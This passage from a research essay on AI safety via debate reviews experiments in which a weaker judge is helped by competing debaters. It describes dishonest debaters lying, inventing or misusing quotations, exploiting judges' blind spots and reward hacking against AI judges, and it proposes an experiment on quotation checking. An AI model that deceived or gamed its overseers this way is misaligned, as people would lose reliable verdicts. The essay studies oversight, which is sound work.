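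The most direct remedy is to obtain the fact, which the theory allows because the oracle can stand for a sensor reading as well as an opinion. Recursive argument makes this less work by first narrowing the dispute to one sensor reading or one bolt. But the reading must come from a source that the debaters can't alter, and repeating the steel test requires more steel. The judge also can't learn anything from Bob's silence beforehand if neither debater can predict the result.

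A forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome. The designers of a debate could hold back the reward until then, much as Grossman's diamond seller backed his claim about weight with a guarantee that the buyer could enforce later. That might work for a forecast of next week's traffic on the bridge. For a forecast of the bridge's condition in 20 years, the judge would have to rely on subclaims she can check now, such as how long similar bridges have lasted, and on her own judgement of how similar those bridges are.

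The judge can also refuse to give the claim any weight. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with feedback from AI judges, includes a strict version of this rule for mathematics. Alice may use standard undergraduate results without proof. If she relies on an advanced theorem or a paper without fully proving the result, the judge must mark her solution incorrect, because she might have invented it. This applies even when the theorem is real and the solution is correct. The judge decides which results count as standard, so the rule replaces one judgement with another that should be easier to make.

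A debate can avoid a false verdict by abstaining. UK AISI notes that prover-estimator debate returns no answer when an argument is too unstable, which is safe but not much use if it happens on most of the questions that matter. The organiser in Zhang and colleagues' example instead rejects the schedule if she runs out of rounds before collecting enough evidence.

A default of that kind favours one side. If nobody inspected girder 4, a judge who gives unsupported claims no weight will believe neither that it is sound nor that it is cracked. Whether the bridge opens then depends on which debater has the burden of proof. Lipman and Seppi's rule put the burden on whoever claims a crack, but an engineer would probably put it on whoever claims the girder is sound. In that case, if no document could show that a girder is sound, an honest debater arguing to open a safe bridge would always lose unless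 the judge could send someone to look.

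## Debate experiments with and without verifiable evidence

If debate depends on hard evidence, judges should do better when debaters can prove more of what they say. Experiments since 2018 cover most of the range. In the first, debaters could do little more than show the judge true facts. In later ones, they argued freely but could also quote a text that the judge had not read, while software checked the quotations. In much of the recent work, there is nothing to quote, and the debaters' only advantage is that they reason better than the judge. The results get weaker in roughly that order, but the experiments also differ in their tasks, their judges and what those judges knew beforehand, so the difference in evidence may not explain the decline.

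### Debates made of true pixels

Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment for their 2018 proposal, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw a digit that the judge could not see. One named it correctly and the other named a different digit. They then took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen four or six. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them. The judge was an image classifier trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It picked whichever of the two claimed digits it rated more likely.

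| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, answers not fixed | Debate, answers fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The results in the last column are more impressive than they look because the dishonest debater could try all nine wrong digits on each image, and a single success counted as a win for the dishonest debater. Both debaters also played very well, because they searched thousands of possible continuations before choosing each pixel and could consult the judge during the search. No later experiment with language has had debaters so close to ideal play.

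The third column shows the results when the dishonest debater can change his answer. Suppose the digit is a 3 and Bob, the dishonest debater, has committed himself to 7. Alice can weaken his claim by revealing a pixel in the bottom curve of the 3, where a 7 has no ink. If Bob hasn't committed himself, he wins whenever the judge settles on any wrong digit, so he can abandon 7 and reveal pixels that suggest an 8. Committing to a digit requires no evidence, but it tells Alice which claim to refute. With six pixels, accuracy was 14.5 percentage points higher when the answers were fixed in advance.

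Most of the lies that still succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues blame a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels with ink. Alice could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and nearly every pixel of a 5 could also belong to an 8. Refutability therefore failed, even though nobody could fake a pixel. Lipman and Seppi's burden of proof would have required Bob to show a pixel that an 8 has and a 5 lacks, but the classifier applied no such rule.

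### Quoting a text the judge has not read

Most debate experiments in ordinary language have used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In one of the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a passage wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole passage then chose between the answers, and the arguments did not help them. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counterarguments, but judges did about as well without any arguments.

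A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported the first clear success. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, argued and judged questions about science fiction stories. Judges could not read the stories. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the website highlighted as genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has a 50 per cent chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend.

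*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Each debater wrote 16 versions of every argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The study also measured how often judges were right without help.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
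|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 debated poorly in 2023. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because Khan and colleagues got much better ones within months, with a newer model and a way of selecting its best arguments.

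In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) then tried two more tasks with hidden texts, one based on Wikipedia articles and the other on experts' explanations of science questions. Across the three hidden-text tasks, all but the weakest of four model judges did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. But all four did best when they read the text themselves.

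Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Double consultancy is a fairer baseline, because the judge hears a separate case for each answer, though the two advisers never respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes this comparison for debaters trained to win. Debate beat single consultancy by nine percentage points on both easy and hard questions. Double consultancy accounted for 8.7 of those points on the easy questions and 5.3 on the hard ones, so most of the benefit came from hearing both sides. Judges were as accurate after one turn of debate as after two, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one turn and three. These results somewhat weaken the case for recursive argument, which depends on opponents answering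 each other, although none of these debates followed a recursive protocol.

### What the quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues came closest to testing the value of quotations directly. They ran three versions of the same task, in which debaters could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo served as debater and judge. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy. They explain that a debater without quotations can lie more easily, and that free text of any kind helped the side defending the wrong answer.

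This is the best experimental support for the economists' view, but it doesn't isolate the effect of verification. The version without quotations removed both the passages and the software's guarantee that they were genuine, so the judge learned less about the story, and would have done so even if every debater had been honest. An experiment on verification alone would have let debaters quote whatever they liked, real or invented, with the software turned off.

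Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotations to decide. In 67 per cent of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 26 per cent, the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting. A check also helps only if the judge pays attention to it, and some model judges gave weight to quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to trust them.

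The earlier experiment with human debaters partly supports the opposite conclusion. Consultants quoted 402 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters combined, and consultancy revealed an average of 5.8 per cent of the story, compared with 3.5 per cent for debate. Yet judges were right more often in debates. The researchers suggest that debaters need less proof than consultants because a claim gains credibility when an opponent fails to refute it, as theorists of recursive argument would expect.

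A simpler explanation, though, is that debaters choose more relevant passages. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and still leave out the passage that matters. In 52 per cent of the errors in consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from the consultant. A debate reveals less text, but two people with opposing aims choose it. Better selection and greater trust in unrefuted claims could each explain the result, and the experiment cannot separate them.

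An opponent in these debates could answer a false claim about the story with a genuine quotation. The judges had no instructions to punish lies heavily, but they usually ruled against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. Most of what the debaters wrote was unverified, but much of it could be checked in ways both sides could foresee, as in the one-pixel game. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates of this kind. Without verified evidence, they write, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right.

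### Genuine evidence and misleading arguments

Checking that quotations are real doesn't stop a debater from misusing them. *Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied debates about whether online videos were scams. Software checked that each quotation appeared in the video's text and that each cited frame existed. The judge could also examine the text and a sample of the frames.

One video offered viewers a chance to win a $50 gift card if they would "like, subscribe and comment". Both sides quoted the offer, the prosecution as evidence of a scam and the defence as an ordinary promotion. All 13 citations in the debate passed the check, but this did not settle whether the offer was a scam.

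Wang and colleagues also had a model write arguments for the wrong verdict using only genuine evidence. They measured how often such an argument changed a judge's correct first verdict. In a second condition, the judge also saw an argument for the right verdict, and each side rebutted the other.

| Judge | Misled by one side alone | Misled after hearing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V (9 billion parameters) | 57.6% | 10.5% |
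| The same model after training on debates | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-VL (235 billion parameters) | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6.1 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Hearing both sides protected six of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested without special training, and it helped the most easily misled ones a great deal. The low figures for the strongest judges are limited reassurance, because the arguments were selected for how well they misled a small model. A debater that had learned the weaknesses of Gemini or Claude might do better against them. Debate did little to improve overall accuracy when the models had no special training. GPT-6.1 classified 88.0 per cent of videos correctly on its own and 87.0 per cent after a debate between copies of itself, while Gemini went from 88.6 to 88.8. Every version used citation checks, so we cannot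 tell from the experiment what effect the checks had.

Other recent experiments rely on looser controls. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) told debaters to attach a web address to each piece of evidence and warned them that they would lose points for misrepresenting it. An address makes a claim easier to check, but somebody still has to open the page. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models accused different suspects in a crime story, using a shared pool of evidence. Their instructions forbade them to invent facts, but a debater trained to win might ignore that. As the paper's title indicates, biases in judgement can undermine a debate even when both sides have the same evidence.

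### Debates with nothing to quote

The hope for debate is that it will help people supervise AI systems that are better at reasoning, and not just better informed. Kenton and colleagues tested this with five sets of questions on general knowledge, mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judge saw everything that they saw. Debate again beat consultancy. Compared with a judge answering alone, the results were mixed:

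| Judge | Effect of debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

The two judges in the middle are the most relevant because they were weaker than the debaters, but not by too much. Debate helped them slightly or not at all, and it made no significant difference on a set of questions with images.

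Some of these failures occurred at the last step, when the judge made its decision. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. Six of those involved ambiguous questions, and one could not be settled without outside facts.

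Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They used 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right, drawn from three sets of very hard multiple-choice questions: GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. In the debates, each model defended its original answer for five turns before a much weaker judge. The researchers compared debate with double consultancy and with their own method, disagreement resolution, in which the models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their minds. The table averages the results over two judges and two pairs of models.

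| Questions | Judge alone | Debate | Double consultancy | Disagreement resolution | Always trusting the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24% | 57% | 56% | 71% | 63% |
| SuperGPQA | 17% | 52% | 59% | 66% | 69% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17% | 38% | 55% | 49% | 62% |
| All three | 19.6% | 49.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Accuracy rose from 19.6 per cent without debate to 49.2 per cent with it, mostly because the debate left the judge with fewer options. The judge alone had to choose from all the listed answers, while the debate narrowed the choice to two, one of which was right, so random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judges scored below that, even though each model was defending an answer it had reached independently, not one it knew to be false.

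Disagreement resolution did better, but one judge accepted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so that judge's accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the models had persuaded each other of the correct answer. Always siding with the stronger model would have done slightly better overall. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models cooperate and reason honestly, and they acknowledge that both methods are vulnerable if a model is dishonest. Disagreement resolution therefore doesn't replace the protection that debate is supposed to offer against a dishonest model.

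Debate can still help judges when there is nothing to quote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gave judges programming problems and visual logic puzzles, along with a solution from a stronger model. A second copy of that model then said whether it agreed with the solution and why. In three of five pairings of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher than when they heard only from the solution's author, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. They improved mainly by accepting fewer incorrect solutions. In the other two pairings, debate made no significant difference.

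Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the pairings where debate failed, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony. This explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis, because there were only five pairings and the successful ones were also the most capable. A critic who names an input on which a program fails gives the judge a claim she can check by tracing through the program. No software guarantees the claim, so it serves as evidence only if the judge can follow the program and does so.

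*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) also reported a success for debate, in a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems. Some of the debaters had a calculator, but the judge did not. The trial compared the score a model would get for arguing the true answer with the score it would get for arguing a false one. Debate favoured the truth more than any other method tested, while consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone. The problems were easy enough that the judge could probably have checked many of the steps itself, so this too may have been a debate whose claims the judge could partly verify.

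All these tests used models that had not learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports an experiment that trained debaters against a judge on mathematics. Debate kept the judge's performance stable, but its accuracy levelled off below that achieved by training on verified answers. Getting the judge to adopt the true solution seemed much harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. The researchers expect that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them, as the ban on citing unproved theorems does.

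### Why the contrast is inconclusive

Debates with checked quotations raised judges' accuracy by roughly 15 to 35 percentage points, and debates without them raised it much less. Much of that difference would appear even if checking had no effect, so these experiments favour hard evidence less strongly than they appear to.

The main reason is that the baselines differ. A judge who can't read the story starts at close to 50 per cent accuracy, so almost any honest information helps. When the judge can already see the whole problem, debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning. Elasky and colleagues suggest that part of the earlier success came from retrieving evidence rather than better checking. They note that debate's advantage weakens when the passage is visible, and cite the two early failures reported by Parrish and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues' finding that every judge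 did best by reading the text also fits this explanation.

The experiments also used different judges. In Khan and colleagues' study, people judged the same debates more accurately than models did, but the reasoning experiments used only model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested both kinds of judge on topics with known answers that laypeople would already have views about, and only the people corrected their judgments. Human judges might therefore have benefited more from the science and mathematics debates than GPT-3.5 or Gemma did.

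Kenton and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They used the same GPQA science questions and the same models in each role, once with no source and once with a source that the debaters could quote. The source was an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so adding it told the debaters which answer was right, gave them facts that the judge lacked, and let them prove what the expert had written. If judges gained more from debate with the source, any of these three changes could be the cause.

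### Switching the check on and off

An experiment that isolated verification would keep the questions, the hidden text, the debaters, the judges and the length limits the same. Only the check would change:

| Condition | What debaters may do | What the judge can learn from software |
|---|---|---|
| Full check | Argue and present quotations, real or invented | Whether each quotation is genuine |
| One challenge | The same | Whether one quotation is genuine, chosen by the opponent |
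| No check | The same | Nothing |

Khan and colleagues ran only the first of these. Comparing the first condition with the last would show how much verification helps when debaters can still put any words they like in front of the judge. The middle condition, which allows one challenge, is the most relevant to recursive argument. If judges did nearly as well with one challenge as with a full check, the threat of exposure would provide most of the benefit of hard evidence. If they did little better than with no check, an unchallenged quotation would deserve much less trust than Irving and colleagues' one-pixel argument implies.

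The debaters would have to know which condition they were in and train to win in it. Otherwise they might keep quoting honestly out of habit, and removing the check would look harmless. This is a real danger with current models, since Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A second test could show new judges the debates from the first condition with the software's marks hidden. This would measure how much judges rely on the marks, separately from how much debaters lie when their quotes aren't checked.

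The experiment would need about 260 independent verdicts in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 74 and 84 per cent accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* collected 154 human debates in about six months. Using model judges would make the experiment cheap, but people might respond differently from models.

The same design could work without a hidden text. In Elasky and colleagues' programming problems, a critic could claim that a solution fails on a particular input, and software could run the program on that input after every such claim, only when the other side disputed the claim, or never. The judge would see the same problem and solution in all three conditions, so the judge's lack of access to a source text could not explain a difference between conditions.
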